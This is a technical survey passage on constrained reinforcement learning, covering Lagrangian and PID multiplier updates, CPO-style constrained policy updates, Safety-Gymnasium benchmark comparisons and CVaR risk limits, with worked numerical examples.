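In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023) prove a convergence rate for the last policy produced by each of two algorithms that update the policy and multiplier at the same pace. They believe this is the first such result for methods of this kind. One algorithm regularises both variables, and the other takes "optimistic" gradient steps, which use the last gradient to predict the next.

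Lu and colleagues compare the later results by the number of policy-gradient evaluations needed to reach an error of ε. If an inner loop solves the regularised problem accurately before each multiplier update, their method needs on the order of 1/ε² evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a single policy update per multiplier update, which is closer to practice, it needs on the order of 1/ε³·⁵ if it starts from a good policy. Halving the error takes about 4 times as many evaluations in the first case and 11 times as many in the second. They also drop the assumption, common in earlier proofs, that every state has some chance of being the starting state. The results cover tables of states and actions, with an extension to policies that are log-linear in hand-chosen features, but not deep networks.

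### Safe episodes that cancel unsafe ones

The quality of the final policy matters little if the harm occurs during learning. Theorists measure performance during learning by *regret*, the total reward lost over K episodes compared with the optimal policy, and by the total constraint violation over the same episodes. The usual definition of violation sums C(π) − d over all episodes, including those in which it is negative, so episodes well under the limit offset those that exceed it.

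After 1,000 rounds of the robot's learning, this sum is only 8, even though the robot has gone fast in 252 of those rounds and exceeded the limit by 3 each time. A stricter measure, Σ max(0, C(π) − d), counts only the excesses and comes to 756. It grows by 3 in every cycle of four rounds, while the usual sum never exceeds 10. The literature calls the stricter versions *strong* regret and strong violation, or regret without cancellation. The usual sum suits costs that can offset one another, such as a charging station's energy bill, but not collisions.

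Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give a Lagrangian algorithm whose regret and violation both grow like √K without cancellation. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, proved that a primal-dual algorithm can also keep both totals growing more slowly than K, which settled a question that Efroni and colleagues raised in 2020. They first proved that the last policy converges, since a policy that stops oscillating has no unsafe episodes left to cancel. Lu and colleagues list this last-policy guarantee as requiring on the order of 1/ε¹⁰ evaluations, though, so halving the error would take about a thousand times the work.

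*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) reaches the √K rate with a primal-dual method. The algorithm sets the multiplier λ to zero when the policy meets the limit under an optimistic estimate, and to a large fixed value when it does not, instead of adjusting λ gradually as is usual.

The bound on accumulated harm grows like √K over K episodes, so four times as many episodes double it, although they halve the bound on average harm per episode. A method that must never break the limit while learning, such as DOPE, has to start from a policy that is already safe.

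### PPO-Lagrangian, step by step

PPO-Lagrangian applies these ideas to neural networks. It trains a policy network and two *critics*, networks that predict future reward and future cost from a given state. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the central formulas. One round of training goes as follows.

1. The agent runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and records the reward and the cost of each step.
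2. It trains the critics on these records.
3. For each action taken, it estimates a reward advantage Aᵣ and a cost advantage A_c. An advantage is the amount by which an action does better (or, for cost, worse) than the policy's average in that state.
4. It combines them into A = Aᵣ − λA_c.
5. It makes actions with a positive A more likely and actions with a negative A less likely. PPO limits how far the probabilities can profitably move in one update.
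6. It compares the average cost per episode, Ĉ, with the limit and updates λ ← max(0, λ + α(Ĉ − d)).

Suppose a car's overtaking manoeuvre has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 1. The combined advantage is +0.5 at λ = 1.5, so the car will overtake more often, and −1 at λ = 3, so it will overtake less often. If there are several limits, each has its own critic and multiplier.

Methods differ in how they update the multiplier λ. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step according to recent gradients, and sets no upper bound on λ. If no policy can meet the limit, an unbounded multiplier keeps rising until the reward has little effect on the policy.

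Replacing Ĉ with the cost critic's prediction lets the critic's bias distort the size of the penalty as well as the direction of the policy update. The replacement is most appealing in *off-policy* methods, which reuse old experience and may have few fresh episodes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) tried it for agents that learn from camera images and found that the bias was enough to prevent them from learning safe policies. Measured episode costs worked, provided that the multiplier's learning rate was low enough.

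### Oscillation as a control problem

A neural network changes a little with each update, so it passes through intermediate policies instead of jumping between extremes like the robot. It still oscillates, because the multiplier λ lags behind the cost. While the cost is above the limit, λ keeps rising, so λ is at its highest when the cost comes down to the limit. The heavy penalty then pushes the cost far below the limit. Now λ falls until the cost is back at the limit, and by then the penalty is too weak to hold it there.

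Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this pattern from control engineering. The standard update adds up past errors, which makes it an *integral* controller, and badly tuned integral controllers produce two waves a quarter of a cycle apart. They replaced the update with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, the most common kind in industry. With g = C(π) − d, it computes

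λ = max(0, K_P·g + K_I·(sum of past g) + K_D·(latest change in g)).

The proportional term raises the penalty as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and removes the increase as soon as the cost returns to the limit. The derivative term raises the penalty while the cost is still rising. Neither term changes the solution, because both are zero once the cost settles at the limit. In simulations of a four-legged robot with a cost limit of 200, the cost oscillated throughout training under the standard update. PID control damped the oscillations and greatly reduced the violations. Its results on the Safety Gym tasks were the best at the time.

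However, PID control has three gains to tune. According to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor to Safety Gym, too large a proportional gain makes the multiplier oscillate again, and too small a gain makes it slow to adjust. Too large a derivative gain amplifies noise in the measured costs. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that PID control often does no better than the plain update.

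*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) proposed active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) instead. First, the method uses a moving target for the cost, which starts at the current level and approaches the limit smoothly. If a policy has a steady cost of 100 and the limit is 25, the target is about 80 at time 1/k and 28 at time 5/k, where k sets the speed. Second, an *observer* keeps a running estimate of everything else that pushes the cost up or down, such as changes in the policy and random noise. The multiplier compensates for this estimate directly, without waiting for errors to add up. The standard update and PID control are both special cases of this method.

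The paper reports that violations became up to 74% less frequent and up to 89% smaller, and that average costs fell by up to 67%, while rewards stayed competitive. These are the best results from simulated tasks in OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning. The paper also derives a minimum observer gain that ensures stability, and suggests that this removes the need for trial and error. But the minimum depends on how strongly the disturbance can react to the cost and to its rate of change, and these constants are not known in advance for a neural network in training. ADRC makes training steadier but does not keep every intermediate policy within the limit, partly because the moving target allows violations early in training by design.

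### Augmented Lagrangians

No rule for the multiplier could cure the robot as long as it fully optimises for the current price, since every price other than 1.5 leads to one extreme or the other. An *augmented Lagrangian* changes the policy's objective instead. It adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation, and the policy maximises

J(π) − ([λ + σ(C(π) − d)]₊² − λ²)/(2σ),

where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and σ sets the strength of the penalty.

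For the robot with σ = 1 and λ = 0, the best policy goes fast on 62.5% of trips, which gives C(π) = 2.5. The update λ ← [λ + σ(C(π) − d)]₊ then raises λ to 1.5 in one step. With this λ, the objective has a unique maximum at p = 0.25, whereas every policy would score the same under the ordinary Lagrangian. The squared term makes the maximum unique because the penalty for an additional fast trip grows as fast trips become more frequent.

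The penalty also acts before the policy reaches the limit. *CSPO* (2026) shows that in APPO, a 2023 version of PPO, the penalty switches on once the cost exceeds d − λ/σ, where d is the limit. With d = 25, λ = 1 and σ = 0.1, it switches on at a cost of 15. According to the same paper, this early action reduces both the oscillation and the multiplier's lag.

Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, apply an augmented Lagrangian to policies that generate actions by gradually removing noise, as image generators do. They attribute the instability of primal-dual training to poor early cost estimates and to the Lagrangian's many bad local optima. The squared penalty term smooths the objective near the constraint limit, and they prove that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged when the multiplier is correct. *PPO-EAL*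 (2026) combines an augmented Lagrangian with a multiplier update that also penalises rapid changes in cost, much as a PID controller does. Its convergence proof requires that PPO's approximation error vanish and that the multiplier change far more slowly than the policy.

A simpler alternative to learning a multiplier is to subtract κ·max(0, C(π) − d) from the objective, which is a fixed weight times the excess over the limit. For the robot, any κ above 1.5 gives exactly the right policy, because the penalty for exceeding the limit outweighs the reward gained. An ordinary fixed penalty fails because it also penalizes cost below the limit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, penalize the excess in each state and prove that this is equivalent to the Lagrangian problem if κ is at least as large as the largest multiplier.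 They could not calculate that multiplier, but κ = 5 worked on all their tasks. Because the network may still output unsafe actions, they add a second stage that corrects them at run time.

### A multiplier for each state

A single multiplier applies the same penalty weight in every state. This suits a limit that must hold on average, but some designers want the limit to hold from every starting state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues argue that a policy trained with a single weight tends to be too cautious in safe states and still unsafe in dangerous ones. Enforcing the limit from every starting state in theory requires a separate multiplier for each state, so earlier researchers trained a *multiplier network* that maps each state to its multiplier.

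Multiplier networks oscillate even more than single multipliers. When the network raises the multiplier for a dangerous state, it tends to raise the multipliers for similar but safe states too. Once the policy learns to avoid a dangerous state, the network is trained on that state less often and may lose the multiplier it had learned, although the state is as dangerous as before. A gradient step on the network's weights also doesn't change each state's multiplier by the amount specified in the theory.

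In May 2026 Zhang, Yang and colleagues proposed two fixes. They add the squared penalty of an augmented Lagrangian, and they compute the correct new multiplier for each sampled state, max(0, λ(s) + σF(s)), where F(s) is positive if the policy will break the limit at some point after s. They then train the network to predict these multipliers by regression. They prove that the multipliers converge and that any policy the process converges to is feasible and optimal. Their derivation, however, assumes that each step uses the policy that fully optimises the augmented Lagrangian, which training a network only approximates. In their experiments the method beat existing ones on both safety and return.

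It is not clear how often the extra network is necessary. In theory, the multiplier for the constraint in *EigenSafe* (2025) should depend on state and action, but the paper uses a single number. In its experiments, that number grew until it was large enough to enforce the constraint. Using such a large multiplier everywhere may make the policy more cautious than necessary in harmless states.

### What holds for neural networks in practice

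The zero-gap theorem and the convergence proofs assume a near-optimal policy for each multiplier and accurate cost estimates, which deep reinforcement learning does not provide. Some proofs also require λ to change more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that many policies may therefore break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. With PPO-Lagrangian, a user can normally expect an average cost near the limit late in training, with individual policies above and below it.

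The average cost is also hard to measure precisely from a small batch. The robot's optimal policy has an average cost of exactly 1, but each trip costs either 0 or 4. The average measured over 30 trips has a standard error of about 0.32, so it will usually fall between 0.4 and 1.6. The multiplier is updated from this measured average, so it fluctuates too. An operator who wants to deploy the last policy should therefore test it on many fresh episodes.

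*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) points out that a policy may also become unsafe again after it has met its limit, because the multiplier then falls and the reward dominates the updates. To keep pushing the policy towards safety, the algorithm samples small changes to each action during training and, if the cost critic rates one as safer, pulls the policy towards it. The paper reports that adding this step to two off-policy Lagrangian algorithms, SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag, led to far fewer violations and smaller oscillations on simulated tasks, with similar or better returns.

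Limits at or near zero, such as a ban on collisions, are especially difficult. Costs cannot be negative, so when d = 0 no policy can have a cost below the limit. The standard update therefore never lowers λ, and Slater's condition fails. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues observed in 2022 that with a limit close to zero, the agent often either stops improving or ends up above the limit. They add that methods which build safety into the training objective rarely reach zero cost, even at convergence.

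Learning the multiplier spares the designer from searching for a weight. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), fixed multipliers of 0.1 and 0.2 led to high constraint costs, while the learned multiplier had the lowest violation rate of all the variants. Early in training, the agent met demand but violated its temperature limits. As the multipliers grew, it learned to stay within the limits and met demand where possible.

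The right multiplier also varies a lot between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 on models that adapt to a new task from their recent episodes. The return stayed above 75% of its value without a penalty up to a multiplier of 1 in a simple grid world, 10 for a simulated car and a running robot, and 30 for two other robots.

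A learned multiplier still needs an initial value and a learning rate. According to *Safety-Gymnasium*, a high initial value makes exploration safer but can keep the agent from learning the task, while a low one delays the search for safe behaviour. If the learning rate is too high, the multiplier oscillates, and if it is too low, training is slow. Much of the other evidence on instability comes from papers that propose a rival method, which looks better against a weak Lagrangian baseline. By contrast, the *GUARD* (2023) benchmark found Lagrangian methods the most effective family on safety overall, ahead of those based on CPO, although they struggled to earn reward on robot arms.

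## Constrained policy updates and benchmark comparisons

A Lagrangian method raises its penalty after the cost exceeds the limit. The alternative is to check each policy change before making it. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) does this for neural networks with an algorithm called CPO, which aims to keep every policy during training within the limit or close to it.

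### How CPO chooses an update

Nobody can measure a new policy's cost without running it, so CPO predicts the cost from data that the current policy π has collected:

predicted cost of π′ = C(π) + E[A_c(s, a)]/(1 − γ).

The states in this average come from the current policy π and the actions from the new policy π′. A_c is the same cost advantage that PPO-Lagrangian uses. The prediction does not account for the different states that the new policy will visit. A car that starts to overtake more often will spend more time in the oncoming lane, where it has little data. The prediction is therefore accurate only if π′ is close to π.

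For this reason CPO restricts π′ to a *trust region*, the set of policies whose average KL divergence from π is at most δ. The KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a general algorithm that preceded PPO, restricts its updates in the same way but has no cost limit.

Even this problem is too slow to solve exactly for a network with thousands of weights. CPO replaces the reward and the cost with linear approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. Write Δ for the change in the weights, g and b for the gradients of reward and cost, and H for a matrix that measures how strongly the weights affect the action probabilities. The update then solves

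maximise g·Δ, subject to C(π) − d + b·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

An invented example with two policy weights, x and y, shows how CPO limits an update. Raising x by 1 adds 4 to the reward and 10 to the cost. Raising y by 1 adds 3 to the reward and nothing to the cost. The trust region is a circle of radius 1. An update that ignored cost would be (0.8, 0.6), which adds 5 to the reward and 8 to the cost. If the current cost is 22 and the limit is 25, x can rise by only 0.3. CPO moves to the edge of the circle at (0.3, 0.95), which adds 4.1 to the reward and brings the cost to the limit of 25.

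If the current cost were 40, x would have to fall by 1.5 to meet the limit, which is more than the trust region allows. In that case CPO takes a *recovery step*, which ignores the reward and reduces the cost as far as it can within the trust region. Here that step is (−1, 0), which lowers the cost to 30 and the reward by 4. The next ordinary update can then reach the limit.

A network does not respond linearly, so CPO finishes with a line search that shortens the step until predictions from the sampled data satisfy the constraints. The step calculation also produces a multiplier for the cost. CPO computes this multiplier from scratch at every update, whereas a Lagrangian method adjusts the multiplier from the previous update.

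### What the bound permits

Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on the cost after one update. If some policy in the trust region has a predicted cost within the limit, and CPO solves the problem exactly (without the linear approximation), then

C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)².

Here ε is the new policy's expected cost advantage in the state where it is largest in absolute value. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the permitted excess is 0.141 × 0.99 × 0.1/0.0001, or about 140. But costs between 0 and 1, discounted at 0.99, can total at most 100, so every policy satisfies the bound at these values. The experiments in the paper used γ = 0.995 and the same δ. With ε still at 0.1, the excess would be about 563 and the largest possible total 200.

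Most of the looseness in the bound comes from one step in the proof. With δ = 0.01, the action probabilities can shift by at most about 7% on average. The proof multiplies this by 2γ/(1 − γ), which is 198, to bound the change in how often the policy visits each state. This gives 14, although two distributions can differ by at most 2 on this scale. Replacing 14 with 2 reduces the permitted excess to 20, which is a real restriction, but a single update could still raise the cost from a limit of 25 to 45.

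The value of ε also depends on the update, and it falls to zero if the policy does not change. However, ε is a maximum over all states, while the trust region limits only an average. A policy can therefore change a great deal in states it rarely visits, such as those just before a crash.

The paper does contain an update that provably keeps every policy within the limit if the first policy is within it. This update adds a safety margin of β√KL to the predicted cost. With the numbers above, β is about 1,400. If the predicted cost stayed the same, a policy with a cost 5 below its limit could therefore move by a KL divergence of only about 0.000013, roughly 1/800 of what CPO's trust region allows. Achiam and colleagues expected such steps to be too small to be practical, so they proposed CPO as a usable approximation.

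"Constrained Policy Optimization" (CPO) compensates for approximation errors by tightening the cost. A second network predicts the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps, and CPO adds this probability to the cost it constrains. In the paper's experiments, simulated robots had to run in a circle without leaving a narrower safe zone, or collect apples without touching bombs. CPO held the tightened cost near its limit, while a Lagrangian method with the standard multiplier update usually met the limit in the end but overshot on the way. With the Lagrangian method, for example, the simulated four-legged robot stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run at around iteration 350, and then its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. These results come from the paper that proposed CPO, and they predate the PID controllers that later made multipliers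 steadier.

### Projection, switching, barriers and penalties

Later methods keep the idea of a restricted update but combine reward and cost differently.

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) introduced PCPO, which takes the best step for reward, then projects the result onto the nearest policy that meets the linearised limit. In the two-weight example with a cost of 22, the reward step to (0.8, 0.6) would break the limit, and the projection moves it back to (0.3, 0.6). This gains less reward than CPO's step, but PCPO needs no separate recovery step because the projection still works when no policy in the trust region meets the limit. Nearness can be measured by KL divergence or by ordinary distance between weights, and in the paper's results the better choice depended on the task.

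CRPO (2021) takes a reward step when the estimated cost is within the limit and a cost step when it is not. Starting at 22, the cost would go to 30, then 20, then 28. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) describes a successor called PCRPO, which softens the switching by averaging the two gradients near the limit. If the gradients conflict, PCRPO first removes from each the part that opposes the other.

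Interior-point policy optimization (IPO, 2020) adds a logarithmic barrier, (1/t)·log(d − C(π)), to the objective. The barrier acts like a multiplier of 1/(t(d − C(π))), which grows as the cost C(π) approaches the limit d. With t = 20, the multiplier is 0.01 when the cost is 5 below the limit and 0.5 when it is 0.1 below. The logarithm is undefined at or above the limit, so IPO must start from a safe policy. C-TRPO (2024) instead puts its barrier in the trust region, so that the region contains only safe policies.

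P3O (2022) combines PPO's clipped updates with a penalty on any excess over the constraint limit. Zhang and colleagues later applied the same kind of penalty in each state. In the version Wagner and colleagues tested, the penalty weight rises steadily to a fixed maximum.

### Two recent methods for very low cost

Wagner and colleagues object to CPO's recovery step when the cost limit is zero. Suppose a robot can enter a room where one action earns a reward and another breaks something. The best policy always enters and never takes the harmful action. A robot that sometimes takes the harmful action can reduce its cost by behaving better in the room or by entering less often. Recovery steps do both, and in a small example of this kind they prove that CPO never again raises the probability of entering. If the robot starts by entering half the time, it can earn at most half of the achievable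 reward.

SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fraction β (0.75 by default) of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region, and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. For problems with finitely many states and actions, the idealised update provably converges to the lowest achievable cost and, if β is below 1, to the best reward at that cost. The practical version mixes the best reward step with the best cost step. It lowers the cost if the step is small enough and the gradients are exact, but reward is guaranteed not to fall only if the cost step does not itself reduce it. SB-TRPO cannot target an arbitrary positive cost limit, and it assumes that training takes place in simulation, where violations do no harm.

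*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) replaces total cost with a risk score between 0 and 1. In its simplest form, the score is the average of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. With γ = 0.99, a violation after 10 steps scores 0.90 and one after 100 steps scores 0.37. If the gradients for reward and risk conflict, the method removes the part of each that opposes the other, as PCRPO does, and takes a weighted sum of what remains. The sum always lies in a cone of directions that improve both reward and risk.

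Hao and colleagues prove that a small enough step of this kind both raises the return and lowers the risk. Under a further condition on the gradients, the policy gets close to the lowest achievable risk within a finite number of updates and stays there. The proofs assume exact gradients and a known bound on how quickly they change, which a user would not have for a neural network. They also show that the risk falls, but not that the cost ends up below a stated limit, so the policy may still be too dangerous after many successful updates.

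The table applies these rules to the two-weight example with a limit of 25. For the cone-constrained method, it uses cost in place of risk and a step of length 1.

| Method | Reward change from a cost of 22 | New cost | Reward change from a cost of 40 | New cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO (reward only) | +5.0 | 30 | +5.0 | 48 |
| CPO | +4.1 | 25 | −4.0 | 30 |
| PCPO | +3.0 | 25 | −4.2 | 25 |
| CRPO | +5.0 | 30 | −4.0 | 30 |
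| SB-TRPO | −2.75 | 14.5 | −2.75 | 32.5 |
| Cone-constrained | +1.6 | 18.8 | +1.6 | 36.8 |

SB-TRPO and the cone-constrained method each take the same step from both starting points because neither uses the cost limit. From a cost of 40, only the cone-constrained step increases reward while reducing cost, but it also reduces cost the least.

### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Most comparisons of these methods use Safety-Gymnasium, which includes all the tasks of OpenAI's original Safety Gym. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) notes that the older benchmark is no longer maintained. In the Goal task a robot drives to a target while avoiding hazards, in Push it moves a box to a target, and in Circle it drives around a circle without crossing two boundaries. The robots include a simple point that turns and drives, a car, and a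 four-legged "Doggo". In the velocity tasks, simulated hoppers and swimmers must move forward without exceeding a speed limit.

The reward in Goal mostly measures progress towards the target, so a robot that moves away from it can finish with a negative total. The cost is typically 1 for a step in which the robot touches a hazard and 0 otherwise, so a near miss adds no cost and gives the agent little warning.

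The usual limit is an average cost of 25 per episode. In an episode of 1,000 steps, this allows contact on one step in forty. Wagner and colleagues argue that such a limit is a tuning parameter, because the amount of violation that learning requires varies so much between tasks. They estimate this amount at about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, 10 when the point robot pushes a box, and well below 1 on the velocity and circle tasks. How demanding a limit of 25 is therefore depends on the task, and in some tasks it can be almost meaningless.

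The average also doesn't show how violations are distributed across episodes. On the hardest Goal task with the point robot, SB-TRPO had an average cost of 18 and a Lagrangian version of TRPO had 17, so both would meet a limit of 25. But 68% of SB-TRPO's episodes had no violation, compared with 79% for the Lagrangian method. The remaining episodes must then have had average costs of roughly 56 and 81, which means the Lagrangian method had fewer episodes with violations, but those episodes had higher costs on average.

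Wagner and colleagues therefore report the share of episodes with zero cost and a "safe reward", which sets the return of every other episode to zero. Methods in which the agent observes its remaining budget address individual runs more directly. Latyshev and colleagues also report the average cost per step over all of training, as Ray and colleagues recommended.

### How the methods compare with Lagrangian ones

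Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven tasks. They set the cost limit to zero and trained each method five times, for 20 million steps per run. The table gives the average reward and cost near the end of training for some of the methods. PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag are the Lagrangian methods.

| Method | Car Circle: reward / cost | Point Goal: reward / cost | Swimmer Velocity: reward / cost |
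|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 8.7 / 22 | 2.8 / 42 | 40 / 6.5 |
| TRPO-Lag | 13 / 18 | 0.11 / 17 | 21 / 6.3 |
| CPO | 0.96 / 0.98 | −1.5 / 9.3 | −3.8 / 0.016 |
| PCPO | 12 / 4.4 | −1.6 / 18 | −8.2 / 73 |
| P3O | 7.6 / 11 | 0.05 / 36 | 110 / 0.22 |
| C-TRPO | 0.56 / 3.9 | −2.5 / 8.7 | −18 / 0.058 |
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 / 0.28 | 2.4 / 18 | 49 / 0.87 |

CPO usually had a much lower cost than the Lagrangian methods but accomplished almost nothing in these three tasks. Most of its updates on Car Circle were perpendicular to the reward gradient or pointed against it, which suggests that it spent much of its time in recovery. SB-TRPO had the best balance on Car Circle, but P3O beat it on both measures in Swimmer Velocity.

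These figures come from the paper that introduced SB-TRPO, and the set-up favours that method. SB-TRPO was designed for a limit of zero, whereas the other methods ran with a software library's default settings and only the limit changed. The Lagrangian methods were at a particular disadvantage because their multipliers can never fall when the limit is zero. SB-TRPO's β was also set to 0.75 after several values were tried, although the paper reports that the results were not very sensitive to it.

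Raising the limit from 0 to 15 reduced the share of CPO's Point Goal episodes without a violation from 86% to 69% and increased its safe reward from −1.3 to 0.29. On Swimmer Velocity, CPO used the extra allowance to violate the speed limit in almost every episode. The share without a violation fell from 99% to 0.1%, and the safe reward stayed near zero.

Hao and colleagues ran their own comparison on four Goal tasks, with five runs per method. The table gives the constraint violation rate and the return over the last tenth of training.

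| Method | Point | Car | Doggo | Racecar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 46.5% / 19.3 | 48.5% / 25.8 | 3.3% / 21.9 | 17.6% / 3.3 |
| CPO | 50.2% / 22.4 | 46.9% / 12.7 | 4.8% / 25.7 | 26.1% / 17.7 |
| P3O | 17.4% / 6.8 | 12.6% / 7.8 | 1.8% / 18.2 | 7.3% / 0.6 |
| PCRPO | 42.8% / 22.0 | 11.9% / 24.9 | 16.8% / 8.8 | 6.6% / 15.2 |
| Cone-constrained | 4.9% / 23.7 | 0.5% / 28.6 | 0.3% / 25.1 | 4.5% / 13.9 |

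The cone-constrained method had the lowest violation rate of these five on every task, though it gave up some return with the racecar. CPO was cautious and unproductive in the SB-TRPO experiments, but here it achieved higher returns than PPO-Lag with three of the four robots and violated the constraints about as often or more often. The two papers' scores are not directly comparable, because returns on the Goal task depend on its difficulty level and CPO's behaviour depends heavily on the limit.

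Hao and colleagues also tested a simpler problem with a known answer, in which a car has to brake before an obstacle. From 15 starting positions and speeds, their method always stopped the car in time, with a cost (which includes braking effort and speed) about 1% above the optimum. CPO also stopped the car every time, but its cost was 39% above. PPO-Lag and P3O each failed from at least one starting point.

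Neither paper settles whether constrained updates are better than Lagrangian ones, since each promotes a new method and treats the older ones as baselines. The GUARD benchmark found Lagrangian methods safer overall than the CPO family, the opposite of what CPO's original experiments suggested. A user with a particular robot and limit would do best to test both kinds. Computing time may also matter. In a timing test by Wagner and colleagues on Point Goal, updating the networks took about ten times as long per round with PPO-Lag as with CPO, and SB-TRPO took a twenty-fifth of CPO's time because it used no critics.

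None of the methods came close to perfect safety on the harder navigation tasks, even with a limit of zero. Wagner and colleagues attribute this partly to rare cost signals and noisy gradient estimates, which affect all the methods, and recommend adding safeguards that operate when the policy is in use.

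## Limits on tail risk and on each single run

Lagrangian methods and CPO normally limit the average cost over all runs. A windblown drone with a cost of 0 in 95% of flights and 20 in the other 5% has an average cost of 1, so it would satisfy any limit of 1 or more. A designer who objects to those bad flights can limit the average over only the worst flights, or apply the limit to every flight.

### Value at risk and CVaR

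The *value at risk* (VaR) at a tail fraction q is the smallest number z such that at most a fraction q of runs have a total cost Z above z. For the drone, the VaR at 10% is 0, because only 5% of flights have any cost. The VaR at 4% is 20. A VaR of at most d means that P(Z > d) ≤ q, so a VaR limit is a chance constraint on the total cost.

VaR does not measure how bad the worst flights are. If the wind kept the drone in the zone for 60 steps instead of 20, its VaR at 10% would still be 0. The VaR of a combined cost can also exceed the sum of the separate VaRs. Two independent drones each have a VaR of 0 at 5%, but at least one of them strays in 9.75% of paired flights, so the VaR of their combined cost at 5% is 20.

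*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction q of runs. The drone's worst 5% of flights all cost 20, so its CVaR at 5% is 20. The worst 10% also include an equal number of harmless flights, so its CVaR at 10% is 10. At 100%, CVaR is the mean over all flights, which is 1. Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002), in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, describe CVaR in general as a weighted average of the VaR and the losses beyond it. For the drone at 10%, the VaR is 0 and the losses beyond it are 20, and each has a weight of one half.

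Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, cover distributions with jumps like this one, which arise whenever a designer works from a finite sample. They also note that CVaR is *coherent*, which means, among other things, that the CVaR of two combined risks never exceeds the sum of their separate CVaRs. For the two drones at 5%, the joint CVaR is 21 and the sum is 40.

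CVaR is never below VaR, so a policy that meets a CVaR limit also meets the chance constraint with the same q and d. The CVaR limit is stricter. With d = 2 and q = 5%, the chance constraint allows one 20-step excursion in 20 flights, while the CVaR limit allows one in 200.

### Learning the threshold with the policy

The worst runs change whenever the policy changes, which makes their average awkward to optimise directly. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, had already found a way to compute VaR and optimise CVaR at the same time. Their formula introduces a threshold ν:

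CVaR_q(Z) = the minimum over ν of ν + E[max(0, Z − ν)]/q.

Raising ν slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the second by P(Z > ν)/q times that amount. The two changes cancel when a fraction q of runs exceeds ν, which is at the VaR. There the expression equals the threshold plus the average excess of the worst runs over it, which is the average cost of those runs. For the drone at q = 10%, the expression is 10 + ν/2 for ν between 0 and 20, so the minimum is 10, at ν = 0.

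A learner can keep CVaR within the limit d without finding the exact minimum, because if the expression is at most d for even one value of ν, its minimum is too. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) therefore treat ν as one more variable to learn. In each round, their algorithm runs the current policy N times and then makes three updates.

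1. The threshold ν rises if more than a fraction q of the runs reach it, and falls if fewer do.
2. The policy shifts towards actions from runs with high returns and away from actions in runs that cost more than ν. The second effect has a weight of λ(Z − ν)/q, so it is strongest for the most expensive runs.
3. The multiplier λ rises if ν plus the average excess divided by q is above d, and falls if it is below.

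Suppose that 5 flights in a batch of 100 cost 20 and the rest cost 0, with q = 10%, d = 2 and ν = 5. Only 5% of the flights reach ν, which is less than q, so ν falls. The estimate of CVaR is 5 + 0.75/0.1 = 12.5. This is above the correct value of 10 because ν has not yet reached its best value of 0. The multiplier rises because the estimate exceeds d, and it would also rise with the correct value.

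The step sizes shrink at different rates, so ν adapts fastest and λ slowest. Chow and colleagues use this separation to prove that the algorithm converges, with probability one, to a locally optimal policy. They assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that runs have bounded length, and that at least one policy keeps CVaR strictly below its limit. A much better policy may exist, and the proof does not bound the tail risk of the policies the algorithm tries before it converges.

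The best action can also depend on the cost so far. A drone that has already spent 15 steps in the zone has more reason to turn back than one that has spent none. Chow and colleagues add a variable to the state that tracks how much more cost the run can incur before it reaches ν. Some of their algorithms use this variable to update at every step, because gradients estimated from whole runs are noisy when the runs are long.

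### Few bad runs, noisy estimates

If 2% of runs exceed the limit, a batch of 100 contains two such runs on average, but 13% of batches contain none and so give the learner no information about how to avoid a violation. The violation rate estimated from a batch is typically off by about 70% of its true value. Reducing this error to 10% takes about 5,000 runs, or about 100,000 if the true rate is 0.1%.

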